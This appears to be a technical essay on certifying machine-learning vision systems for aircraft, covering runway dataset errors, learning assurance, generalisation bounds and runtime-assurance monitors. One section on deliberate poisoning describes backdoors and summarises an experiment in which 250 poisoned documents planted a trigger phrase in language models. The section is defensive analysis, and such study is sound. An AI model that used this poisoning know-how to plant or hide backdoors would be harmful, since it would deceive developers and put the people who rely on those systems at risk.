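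The separate test set can be fairly small if it only has to detect a constant offset. If individual errors scatter by five pixels, the average over 103 independent images is uncertain by only about half a pixel, so an offset of three pixels would be obvious. Testers have to average the errors with their signs, but common detector scores instead use *intersection over union*, the area where the predicted and labelled boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. For two boxes w pixels wide, one shifted sideways by s, this is (w − s)/(w + s). A runway 45 metres wide fills about 140 pixels at 280 metres, so a three-pixel shift gives 0.96, which passes even the strictest threshold in the usual score, 0.95.

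Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images automatically, from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, and they acknowledge that miscalibration could cause errors. Both the training and test images came from this collection, so a constant calibration error would affect the labels in both. This would raise the test score of a network that had learned the error from the real training images, and lower the score of a network trained only on synthetic images, even where its predictions were correct.

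### From rendered runways to real ones

Even with perfect labels, a network trained on rendered images may do worse on photographs. Researchers usually measure this with average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more runways and falls with false detections, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The detector in *YOLO-RWY* (2024), trained only on LARD's synthetic images, scored 0.760 on synthetic test images, 0.611 on ordinary real images and 0.413 on difficult real ones. Further training on real images raised its score on the difficult ones to 0.579.

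This drop probably has other causes besides the artificial look of the training images. Ducoffe and colleagues note that runways tend to appear further towards the bottom right in the real images, apparently because of where the cameras were placed in the cockpit. The synthetic images show only clear daylight. People labelled the real images by hand, so the score would also fall if their definition of a corner differed slightly from the one used in the program.

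Networks can also learn the peculiarities of one rendering tool. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors on different combinations of their five image sources. The one trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the remaining sources. Training on all five gave the best average result. The comparison used only rendered test images, so it doesn't show how much mixing sources would help with real runways.

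Chigot and colleagues did test on real images, from eight airports that their networks had not seen. They compared 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports with 10,000 X-Plane images from 199 airports, half of them showing night scenes. No real night images were in the training data. The average precision, here as a percentage, was:

| Training images | Real daytime test | Real night test |
|---|---|---|
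| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The network trained on real images was nearly useless at night, and synthetic night images closed much of the gap. By day, the synthetic images did about as well as the real ones, which seems to contradict the poor result for X-Plane in LARD 2.0. But the comparison was uneven, because the synthetic set was ten times larger and covered ten times as many airports. Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, found that airport location was the most important thing to vary in such a dataset. All of Chigot and colleagues' networks had also been trained earlier on ordinary photographs, which the researchers suggest taught them features useful for real images.

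A network trained on few airports may also learn from their surroundings. Cappi and colleagues sort visual cues by how much a detector should depend on them. The detector should use the runway's outline and main markings. It may use tyre marks or the control tower, but it must still work without them, because many runways lack them. It should not use the colour of the surrounding vegetation, and if it does, developers should change the training data or retrain it. The original training set has only 16 airports, so it probably contains some misleading coincidences of this kind.

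Other gaps come from decisions about what to include. The first version of LARD covered only approaches with a single runway to choose from, although Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. Google Earth Studio could not produce realistic night scenes or bad weather, so Cappi and colleagues narrowed the ODD to clear daylight. The dataset is complete for that narrower ODD, but the aircraft is safe only if something prevents the crew from relying on the detector at dusk or in rain.

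### Deliberate poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Crude poisoning makes the model worse in general, which testing may reveal. A *backdoor* is harder to find, because the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary test images won't contain the trigger, so the model can pass every test its developers think of.

Attackers can also change the images the model receives in flight without altering the model, for example by tampering with markings on the ground. This affects only aircraft that pass while the change is in place. Poisoning alters the weights before delivery, which creates a systematic fault in every aircraft of the type. Some backdoors need both poisoning and a physical change, since someone may have to place the trigger in the camera's view.

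Many people and organisations handle a runway dataset before training begins. Its developers may take images from mapping companies and simulator makers, videos that strangers posted on the web, and corner coordinates from an open database. They may hire contractors to label the images, and they often start from a network that someone else trained on general photographs. An employee with access to the labelling program or the training computers could do as much harm as any outsider.

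The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) warns that existing aviation security standards may help protect the software on the aircraft, but not the data and computing environment used to produce the model. According to the association, guidance at the time did not protect against data poisoning, and the joint American and European committee on learned components was addressing accidental errors but not attacks. The association asked the committee to cover attacks in the first edition of its standard.

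The amount of data an attacker would have to corrupt is easier to estimate for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. From these documents, the models learned to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

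The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. The success of attacks during fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Models with these backdoors behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent.

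The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to runway detectors. The experiments used text, a different kind of network and a few simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not show that the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally give a language model. Runway datasets are also much smaller and more carefully assembled than text from the public web, so an attacker has fewer chances to tamper with them. But a detector usually trains on each image many times. Chigot and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with eight images each, so their real-only network trained on each of its 1,000 images about 80 times. This repetition might let an attacker succeed with fewer examples.

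The result does give developers a reason not to rely on adding clean images, which may not make a fixed number of poisoned ones harmless. A requirement that, say, 99.9 per cent of the data be clean could therefore be falsely reassuring, since it would permit 110 bad images in a dataset of 110,000. Automatic labelling is a further concern, because changing one runway's coordinates in LARD's database would mislabel about 450 images at once.

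### Defences

A provenance record lists where each image and label came from, which tools produced it and who has changed it since. Digital fingerprints of the files show whether anyone has altered them since the record was made. LARD 2.0 is a good basis for such a record because its scenario files state the camera position, runway, time and coordinate database for each image. Another team could render the same scene and compare the results. But a record can only show that the data match their source, and the source may contain errors. The open database of runway corners had a known origin and was still wrong by several metres. The record also cannot cover processing that a supplier does not disclose. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google does not disclose how its tool combines and adapts satellite images, and that this processing may introduce biases.

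Independent labelling finds mistakes in the source as well as later tampering, but it is expensive. Cappi and colleagues considered it too costly to label enough real images for training, so a second team would probably check only a sample. If an attacker had corrupted 250 of LARD 2.0's images, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about one time in ten. Two teams can also make the same mistake if their instructions are unclear, for example about which painted line marks the start of the runway. Checking labels will not expose a poisoned image whose label is correct.

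Coverage checks compare the data with the ODD. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) states that data must be at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Cappi and colleagues checked whether LARD's images were representative and complete by plotting where the aircraft and runways were in them. They found few images in which the runway looked very large, and warned that this could bias the network when the aircraft is close to landing. However, they compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed represented the ODD faithfully. Most images in both sets came from the same generator, so this comparison cannot reveal conditions that the generator never produces.

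Coverage checks can also reveal data from outside the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that only 7,868 of 12,212 LARD training images, or 64 per cent, were inside the stated ODD. Images from outside it are not necessarily harmful. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways within the ODD and another that also learned from runways slightly outside it. The first found a little over half of the runways in this border zone, and the second found 95 per cent. The second scored lower within the ODD, mainly because the scoring counted its extra detections as false. Developers therefore need to decide how the detector should behave at the border before they delete any images. Coverage checks won't find wrong labels or hidden triggers, because an image with either can still be inside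 the ODD.

In an outlier search, developers look for examples that differ from the rest, or whose labels don't match the predictions of a model trained on other data. Bougacha and colleagues rejected images with the camera inside a hill, missing markings or a runway whose surface rose and fell every few tens of metres. Their dataset ended up with about 110,000 images instead of the roughly 150,000 planned. This works well for isolated faults, but it would never find the three-pixel offset, because every label has the same error and none stands out. It can also remove unusual images that the network needs, such as night landings in a collection that has very few of them.

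Developers who suspect poisoning can retrain the model on a smaller set of data they trust. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. The speed depended on how they had inserted it, and they had too few cases to explain why. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to check that the backdoor had gone. Starting again from an untrained network avoids this problem, but a small trusted set may leave large gaps. A company could use real photographs from its own flights, but Chigot and colleagues' network scored only 15 per cent at night after training on 1,000 real photographs.

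## Camera-based landing and traffic detection: assuring the learning process

Checks on data are one part of *learning assurance*, which also covers how developers train a model, test it and install it in the aircraft. Much of the method comes from joint projects between regulators and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. EASA and Daedalean published a first report in March 2020, using a system that guides an aircraft to a runway as their example. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), first published in May 2021, they used a system that detects other aircraft. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a year-long project with the FAA in which Daedalean applied the method to its landing system. The paper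 is the developers' assessment of their own product, but it reports weak results as well as good ones.

### The two systems

The landing system uses one forward-facing camera, which takes six 12-megapixel images a second. The system works in daylight, from 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles (560 metres) before the runway. One network finds runways in the whole image, and a conventional tracker follows each of them across images. Once the pilot has selected a runway, the system crops the image around it, resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to another network, the runway extractor.

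The extractor outputs six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image. Two are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended. Three are angles, and the last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. A conventional program converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. It also needs the runway's true width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one further away. Balduzzi and colleagues chose not to locate the runway's four corners, because trees can hide them and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in altitude.

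A Kalman filter, also conventional software, then combines the estimates over time. It predicts the aircraft's next position from a model of the descent, then averages this prediction with the new estimate, giving the estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. This reduces random errors, since the average of k independent errors with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ/√k. The filter doesn't remove an error that is the same in every image, and it gives bad estimates too much weight if the network underestimates its uncertainty.

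The extractor estimates that uncertainty by running four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Each outputs an estimate and a variance, which is the predicted average squared error of that estimate. The combined variance is the average of the four variances plus the variance of the four estimates, so it rises when the estimates differ more. But all four networks learned from the same images, so they may make the same errors. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete assessment would require studying how the networks' failures differ.

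The traffic detector has a similar structure. A conventional program masks any part of the aircraft visible in the image and divides the rest into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A network draws boxes around flying objects in each tile and gives each box a category, such as helicopter or drone, and a confidence value. A tracker then subtracts the aircraft's own movement and links the boxes from successive images. It hides a new track from the pilot until further detections confirm it. The tracker extrapolates an object's path if the network misses the object in a few images, and deletes the track if the detections stop. Trackers can also use machine learning, but Cima and colleagues chose a conventional one because it is easier to analyse for safety.

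Existing collision-avoidance equipment depends on other aircraft carrying compatible equipment, but a camera can also detect aircraft without it. Cima and colleagues intend the detector to supplement the existing equipment. In the version that advises a pilot, the display can show a small picture of each detected object so the pilot can check it.

As with the sign detector, the required assurance level depends on the pilot's role. If the system gives wrong landing guidance without flagging it, Balduzzi and colleagues grade the failure as major when a pilot is flying in good visibility, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. The guidance function then needs level C. If the same guidance steers an aircraft without a pilot, the failure is catastrophic and the function needs level A.

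### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. Learning assurance adds a second V in the middle, making a W. Developers have to build and verify a model twice, once on the training computers and again on the aircraft's hardware.

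The process starts with data requirements, which turn the ODD into measurable limits. The runway extractor, for example, had to work at approach angles between 2.5 and 8 degrees and on images with a brightness between 30 and 140. The list of limits is the evidence from this step, and it is meant to prevent an ODD so vague that nobody can tell which data are missing. Some conditions, such as the appearance of the land around a runway, are hard to express as measurable limits.

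In data preparation, developers collect and label the images. Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and added 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling the real images took about 20 seconds each, or roughly 1,100 hours in total. To limit labelling errors, the developers inspected a random sample of each batch and could accept or reject the batch, but not correct it themselves. Digital fingerprints linked each dataset and model to the files it came from.

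The main evidence from this step is a coverage analysis, which looks for gaps in the data. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the ranges of the aircraft's position measurements into 1,000 combinations and found images for about 700. Many of the combinations without images were dangerous to fly, such as steep approaches far to one side. The data also had too few images of bad weather, and none of deserts or of runways wider than 50 metres. The team concluded that the data were not complete enough.

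Before training, developers fix the candidate designs, the measures of success and the target values, so that they can't lower the standard later. They then record every attempt. In an example with the runway detector, the first network's error fell on the training images but rose on the validation images, a sign of memorisation. The developers simplified the network and varied the training images more, but it then did poorly on both sets. They lowered both errors by adjusting the size of the training steps and varying the images further. These error curves are the evidence that the model has neither memorised its examples nor remained too inaccurate.

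Developers verify the trained model by running it on the test set, measuring the errors, examining the worst ones and looking for misleading cues. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred one small square of an image at a time and recorded how much the estimated position changed. The network relied mainly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon. On one approach to Buochs, in Switzerland, the surroundings became more important as the aircraft got closer. The largest errors involved runways that were very distant or very close, and one apparent error turned out to be a wrong label.

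Balduzzi and colleagues did not prepare a test set, partly because of the cost and partly because the system was still in its design phase. They instead evaluated the network on the validation images, which they had already used in choosing it, so the results were probably too optimistic.

During implementation, developers move the model to the aircraft's computer. They may have to convert it to another format, store its weights with less precision or delete some of them. They record each change. To verify the implementation, they run the same images through the converted model, compare its errors with the original's, and measure its speed and memory use. This should reveal damage caused by the conversion. Daedalean flew its landing system on ordinary development hardware with software that was not meant to meet DO-178C, so the project didn't show that these steps work for a certifiable computer.

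Finally, developers review the whole process to confirm that no test images leaked into training and that the data met the requirements, then return to conventional verification of the complete system.

### Errors on new runways

Balduzzi and colleagues used several groups of validation images. One contained images withheld at random from approaches that were otherwise in the training set. The network might have trained on almost the same view, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later, so this group tested little more than its memory. Another contained only runways that were absent from the training set. An example from partway through training shows how much the results differed:

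| Measure | Withheld images of known approaches | New runways |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, vertical: median error | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels |
| Vanishing point, vertical: 95 per cent of errors are below | 16.8 pixels | 292.4 pixels |
| Vanishing point, vertical: errors within the stated standard deviation | 73% | 23% |
| Left-right angle: median error | 0.4° | 1.7° |
| Left-right angle: errors within the stated standard deviation | 78% | 22% |

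If errors follow a normal distribution, about 68 per cent of them should be within one standard deviation. A share of 23 per cent means the real errors were about 3.4 times as large as the network predicted, assuming they were centred on zero. The Kalman filter would give the estimates far too much weight.

The problem also occurred at a runway the network had seen in training. At Brno, in the Czech Republic, the developers trained the network on some approaches and withheld others entirely. On the withheld approaches, the median error in the vertical position of the vanishing point was 6.2 pixels, and again only 23 per cent of errors were within the stated standard deviation.

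Balduzzi and colleagues analysed the errors further and found that those on new runways were also biased. They concluded that the network had memorised some features of the training runways. They proposed collecting images of more runways, simplifying the network or varying the training images more.

Daedalean's monitor for out-of-distribution inputs was designed mainly for a different problem from these errors. It rejects an image if the extractor's combined variance is above a threshold, so a wrong estimate with a low stated variance would pass. In tests, it separated images of runways well from false detections that contained no runway. Those tests counted new runways as valid inputs, so they do not show that the monitor can recognise when a runway is unfamiliar.

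### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a model can be on new inputs than on the examples its developers have. It has the form:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

Here E_in is the model's average error on the developers' n examples, and E_out is its average error over all the inputs it could receive in service. The gap is less than ε unless the developers drew unrepresentative examples, which has a probability of at most δ. The examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

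The size of ε depends on how many different models the training could have produced. If there are N possible models and errors are scored from 0 to 1, a simple bound gives:

ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Each network in the runway extractor has about 2.25 million weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, N is 2 to the power of 72 million, and ln N is about 50 million. With 200,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε is about 11. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing ε to 0.05 would take about 10 billion independent images, or more than 50 years of filming at six images a second.

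This bound is loose because it has to cover every possible model, including those that only memorise their examples. Researchers have found tighter bounds by using properties of the trained network, such as how far it can be compressed. Even so, Balduzzi and colleagues cite an image classifier whose measured accuracy was 65 per cent, while such a bound guaranteed only a little over 5 per cent.

Testing a finished model on fresh data gives a much better bound. N is then 1, and about 600 independent images are enough for an ε of 0.05. Balduzzi and colleagues used a bound of this kind for the extractor's average error, measured in units of its stated standard deviation:

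ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the errors and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which comes from the normal distribution. They assumed that σ was below 5 and set δ to about 10⁻⁸. With a hypothetical million test images, ε is 0.029. The project's validation sets had about 12,000 images in total, for which the same formula gives an ε of 0.26.

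Images from the same approach are not independent either. An approach lasts about 90 seconds and produces 540 images, so a million images would come from about 1,850 approaches. If every image in an approach had the same error, ε would rise from 0.029 to 0.67. The average error can also be small even when a few images have large errors, or when positive and negative errors cancel out.

A more basic problem with the guarantee is that Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the calculation. Its errors were clearly biased, which would have distorted their later analysis of the filter. They stated this openly and attributed the bias to too little training data, but the resulting bound does not apply to a system that might be used on runways like the one they omitted.

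Balduzzi and colleagues do not treat the bounds as sufficient evidence. They compare test-based bounds to running a program, and complexity-based bounds to inspecting its code. Weak complexity bounds can still help developers choose between designs by showing which are more likely to memorise. The safety case would also include the coverage analysis, the study of the worst errors, the monitor and the filter. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but several of these measures depend on the same data. If a type of runway is missing from the dataset, the training, the error measurements and the bound will all omit it.

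### Flight tests in Florida

Daedalean tested the landing system on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board. Its commercial partner Avidyne provided the aircraft, according to AVweb (2022), as well as the pilot. The aircraft made two flights with 18 test approaches:

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses during deliberate swerving |
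| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good guidance, despite strong glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Useful guidance, which began later as the light faded |

The losses during swerving happened because the prototype's computer could search the whole image for runways only once every 1.4 seconds. On the two failed approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system could not establish a track on the correct one. It reported very high uncertainty and so gave no guidance, which is a safe way to fail when a pilot is flying.

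Other failures were more surprising. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. On one approach to Vero Beach 12R, it underestimated both distance and altitude because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong, an error that better training of the networks would not have prevented. On the last landing, in low light outside the ODD, the system didn't find the runway, although the FAA pilots could see it.

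The flights showed that the system could work in real conditions and on runways it had not been trained on, but they were a weak test of its accuracy. The developers compared its estimates with GPS positions that they assumed were accurate to about 10 metres, so they could not measure small errors. They had also switched off the out-of-distribution monitor because it was unfinished. Even 18 flawless approaches would have shown only that the failure rate for such approaches was below about 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

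### Certifying the traffic detector

Daedalean's first candidate for certification was its traffic detector. The version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, combines Daedalean's networks with Avidyne's hardware. It can detect a Cessna 172, a small four-seat aeroplane, from two miles (3.2 kilometres), according to Aerospace Testing International. If two such aircraft approach head-on at 120 knots each, the pilot has about 26 seconds from detection before they would collide.

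Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports that Avidyne applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which permits a change to an existing aircraft design. The FAA was to certify the product at level C while EASA validated it. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), the regulators had completed two of four planned audits by June 2025, and certification of PilotEye and its helicopter version was expected by the end of that year. In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

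Level A is still further off, and the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues assessed for it in July 2026 is only hypothetical.

### Whether a disciplined process is enough

The strongest claim for learning assurance is that a disciplined process makes the remaining learning errors rare enough to accept. Aviation already relies on a similar claim for conventional software. The landing project supports part of the claim for learning assurance. By testing the network separately on new and familiar runways, the developers discovered that it had memorised some of its training runways. A random split of the images would have hidden this and produced misleadingly good results.

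But finding errors does not show that few remain. The developers labelled the data carefully, controlled the training and analysed the extractor in several ways, yet its errors on new runways were still large and biased. They knew that their data were incomplete and they had no test set, so this was not a fair test of a finished product. A later version trained on many more runways might do far better, but the project contains no evidence that it would be good enough.

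The amount of evidence needed is also a problem. The million test images in the bound calculation would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. If the system guided all of the roughly 1,850 approaches in those 46 hours without a dangerous error, the developers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1.6 approaches in 1,000. For an aircraft that makes one approach per flight hour, that is about 160 times the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition.

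The advisory version therefore depends heavily on the pilot, who can see the runway and ignore bad guidance. An autonomous aircraft lacks this check, so for that version Balduzzi and colleagues require, in addition to the learning process, an independent function that compares the guidance with data from other sensors.

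## Runtime assurance: a checked backup behind an unproven function

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a common proposal for checking a learned function without relying on a pilot. A monitor checks the unproven learned function in flight, and a switch gives control to a simpler, conventionally assured backup when a check fails. If this works, designers need strong evidence about the monitor, the switch and the backup, but less about the learned function.

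### From Simplex to an aircraft standard

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture pairs a highly reliable subsystem with one that performs better but is less reliable. In the University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which is based on Sha's slides, a safety check and a switch determine which subsystem controls the output. Crenshaw (2008) explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the reliable subsystem while gaining the features of the other.

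Sorting a list shows the principle. Suppose a fast new program usually sorts correctly, but nobody can prove that it always does. A short check can confirm that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the system discards the output and runs bubble sort, a slow method that engineers can easily verify. The final list is therefore correct even when the new program fails.

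An aircraft can't take back a bad command in this way. Its monitor has to detect danger while the backup can still recover.

ASTM International, a standards body, adapted the pattern for aviation in its standard practice F3269. The 2021 edition covers methods of safely bounding the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the pattern in detail. The monitor receives trusted inputs and checks for invalid inputs, abnormal outputs or faulty execution in the unproven function. If it detects any of these, it triggers a switch to one or more backups. The monitor, switch and backups form a wrapper, which must meet a higher assurance level than the function inside it.

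Designers also have to decide which programs belong inside the wrapped function. Daedalean's landing system, for example, crops and resizes each image before the runway extractor processes it. If the monitor used the cropped image too, one fault in the cropping program could cause errors in both, so that program would need the same level of assurance as the monitor. The monitor could use the raw image instead, but then its results might not be synchronized with the network's.

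### Leaving time to recover

Suppose a learned function controls an aircraft's descent, and the aircraft must stay at least 150 metres above the ground until it begins its approach. The backup is an automatic pull-up. The numbers are illustrative.

Let w be the rate of descent, τ the delay between reaching the switching altitude and starting the pull-up, and a the upward acceleration during the pull-up. The aircraft loses wτ of height during the delay and a further w²/2a before it stops descending:

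height lost = wτ + w²/2a

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 30 + 40 = 70 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch at 220 metres or higher. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Situation | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Lowest safe switching altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady descent at 20 m/s | 30 m | 40 m | 220 m |
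| The delay is one second longer | 50 m | 40 m | 240 m |
| The learned function pushes the nose down during the delay, adding 3 m/s² | 33 m | 60 m | 244 m |
| Steady descent at 40 m/s | 60 m | 160 m | 370 m |

The nose-down push matters because the learned function still has control during the delay, and the designer can't assume its behavior won't get worse in that time. Designers can reduce the extra margin by limiting how sharply the function may command a descent, as engineers have done with controllers that adapt in flight.

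Doubling the descent rate quadruples the height lost in the pull-up. A fixed switching altitude of 370 metres would cover both rates, but it would interrupt many safe, gentle descents. A better monitor calculates the switching altitude from the current descent rate.

To pull up safely, the aircraft needs enough airspeed to climb and a path clear of ridges, as well as enough altitude and a low enough descent rate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the monitor may admit a command only if carrying it out keeps the aircraft within its safety limit and keeps the fallback feasible. The monitor must therefore reject an otherwise harmless command if it would leave the aircraft too slow to pull up.

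The switch also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned function. If the function regained control as soon as the aircraft climbed back through the boundary, it could start the same dive again.

### What each arrangement can detect

Fenn and colleagues compare several ways of building a learned function into an aircraft system. The table shows what each one detects and which assurance level the learned part must meet if the whole function needs level A.

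| Arrangement | What it detects | Level of the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel: the learned function alone | Nothing | A |
| Active monitor: a monitor can disconnect the output or mark it invalid | Outputs that are wrong or badly timed | C, with the monitor at A |
| Backup: the learned function hands over when it detects its own failure | Loss of the function, and any errors that self-tests catch | C, with the backup at A |
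| Monitor and backup together, including RTA | Bad inputs, bad outputs or unsuitable conditions, depending on what the monitor observes | At least C, with the monitor, switch and backup at A |
| Value overriding: a safe value replaces an uncertain one | Stated uncertainty above a threshold | No agreed reduction |
| Function modification: a conventional program enlarges the boxes around detected objects | Nothing, but it compensates for inaccurate boxes | No agreed reduction |
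| Input partitioning: a conventional channel handles inputs on which the network is weak | Inputs from those regions | A |

An active monitor is enough on its own only if the aircraft can do without the function. Disconnecting a faulty traffic display may be acceptable, but disconnecting the only source of landing guidance in an aircraft without a pilot is not. A backup without a separate monitor can take over, but it relies on the learned function to detect its own errors, and Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned perception systems can do this.

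Combining the two solves both problems, provided the monitor checks the right things. To build a monitor that checks only inputs, designers need to know which inputs the network handles badly. To build one that checks only outputs, they need to define a safe output, which is hard without knowing what the output was based on. A monitor can also have its own sensor, for example to measure the light level and reject a network trained only for daylight when it is too dark. This works if designers know which conditions harm the network's performance.

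Value overriding relies on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, which can be too low. On new runways, the errors of Daedalean's extractor were over three times as large as it predicted. Some versions of value overriding, developed for cars, also allow more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues object that this uses up safety margins meant for unforeseen conditions, which violates aviation's fail-safe concept.

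The function modification in the table comes with a mathematical proof that the enlarged box will contain the whole object. But the proof applies only when the network has found the object, because a missed aircraft has no box to enlarge.

With input partitioning, each channel handles its share of the inputs alone, so no channel backs up another. A design that pairs the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu with a lookup table works this way, and the network's assurance level is no lower than it would be without the table.

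The reduction from level A to level C also requires the monitor to detect every failure condition of the learned function correctly in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function may disable the monitor. Designers can claim the reduction only once, so they can't use it for the network if they have already used it for the larger system around it. Fenn and colleagues think isolating the monitor is possible in principle, but they are unsure whether a learned function can reach level C or whether a monitor can detect all of its failures. Daedalean sought to certify its traffic detector at level C too, so developers who use RTA still have to do learning assurance.

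### Experience in flight

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example of a monitor with an automatic backup. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to operational F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots.

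Fenn and colleagues cite work on Auto GCAS as "compelling evidence" that RTA works well in aviation, though Auto GCAS contains no learned function. The unproven part is the pilot, who may be distracted or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system's success shows that a monitor can wait until late in a dive and still leave enough height to recover. The danger of hitting the ground is unusually easy to define, because the ground stays in place and engineers can map it in advance. A monitor for a neural network that processes camera images has no similar map of the situations in which the network will be wrong.

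Software trained by machine learning first controlled the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, in December 2022. In 2023 it flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Pilots on board the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA, the defence research agency that ran the programme, reported that they did not have to during the dogfights.

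These flights show that a learned controller can fly a fast aircraft through demanding manoeuvres. They are weaker evidence for RTA, because the people on board were an important part of the protection. DARPA also reported that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights, so no single version was tested for long, and certification would require still more evidence than a long test.

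### The chance that both channels fail

Engineers cannot just multiply the failure probabilities of a learned function and its backup, because the situations that are hard for one may be hard for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that they can instead multiply the probability that the first channel fails when called on by the probability that the second contains any faults. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody expected it to be free of faults. The second system was hard-wired and simple enough that it might be.

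Let channel A be the complex one and channel B the simple one. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that its design contains any flaw that could ever cause a critical failure. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The first step holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect. This step is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The second step holds because B's design either has a flaw or does not, whichever demand arrives. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that A failed on one demand does not change the probability that B has a flaw. It could greatly change the probability that B fails on that same demand, so multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be wrong.

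Suppose a learned landing function gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 1,000, and assessors put the chance of a design flaw in the monitor and backup at one in 1,000. The chance of an unrecovered failure is then at most one in a million per approach. At one approach per flight hour, this is well within the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. Testing 3,000 independent approaches without a dangerous error would support the learned function's failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. To reach 10⁻⁹ with the same learned function, the assessors would have to put the chance of a flaw in the monitor and backup at one in a million.

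The result is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the backup has no flaw, in which case this kind of failure never happens, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it has a flaw shared by every aircraft of the type. In the worst case, aircraft across the fleet would then fail on one approach in 1,000.

The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel must be able to make the system safe without the other. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so the backup must be able to do more than stop the learned function.
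- There must be little machinery besides the two channels. In an aircraft, p_B has to cover the monitor, the switch and the backup together.
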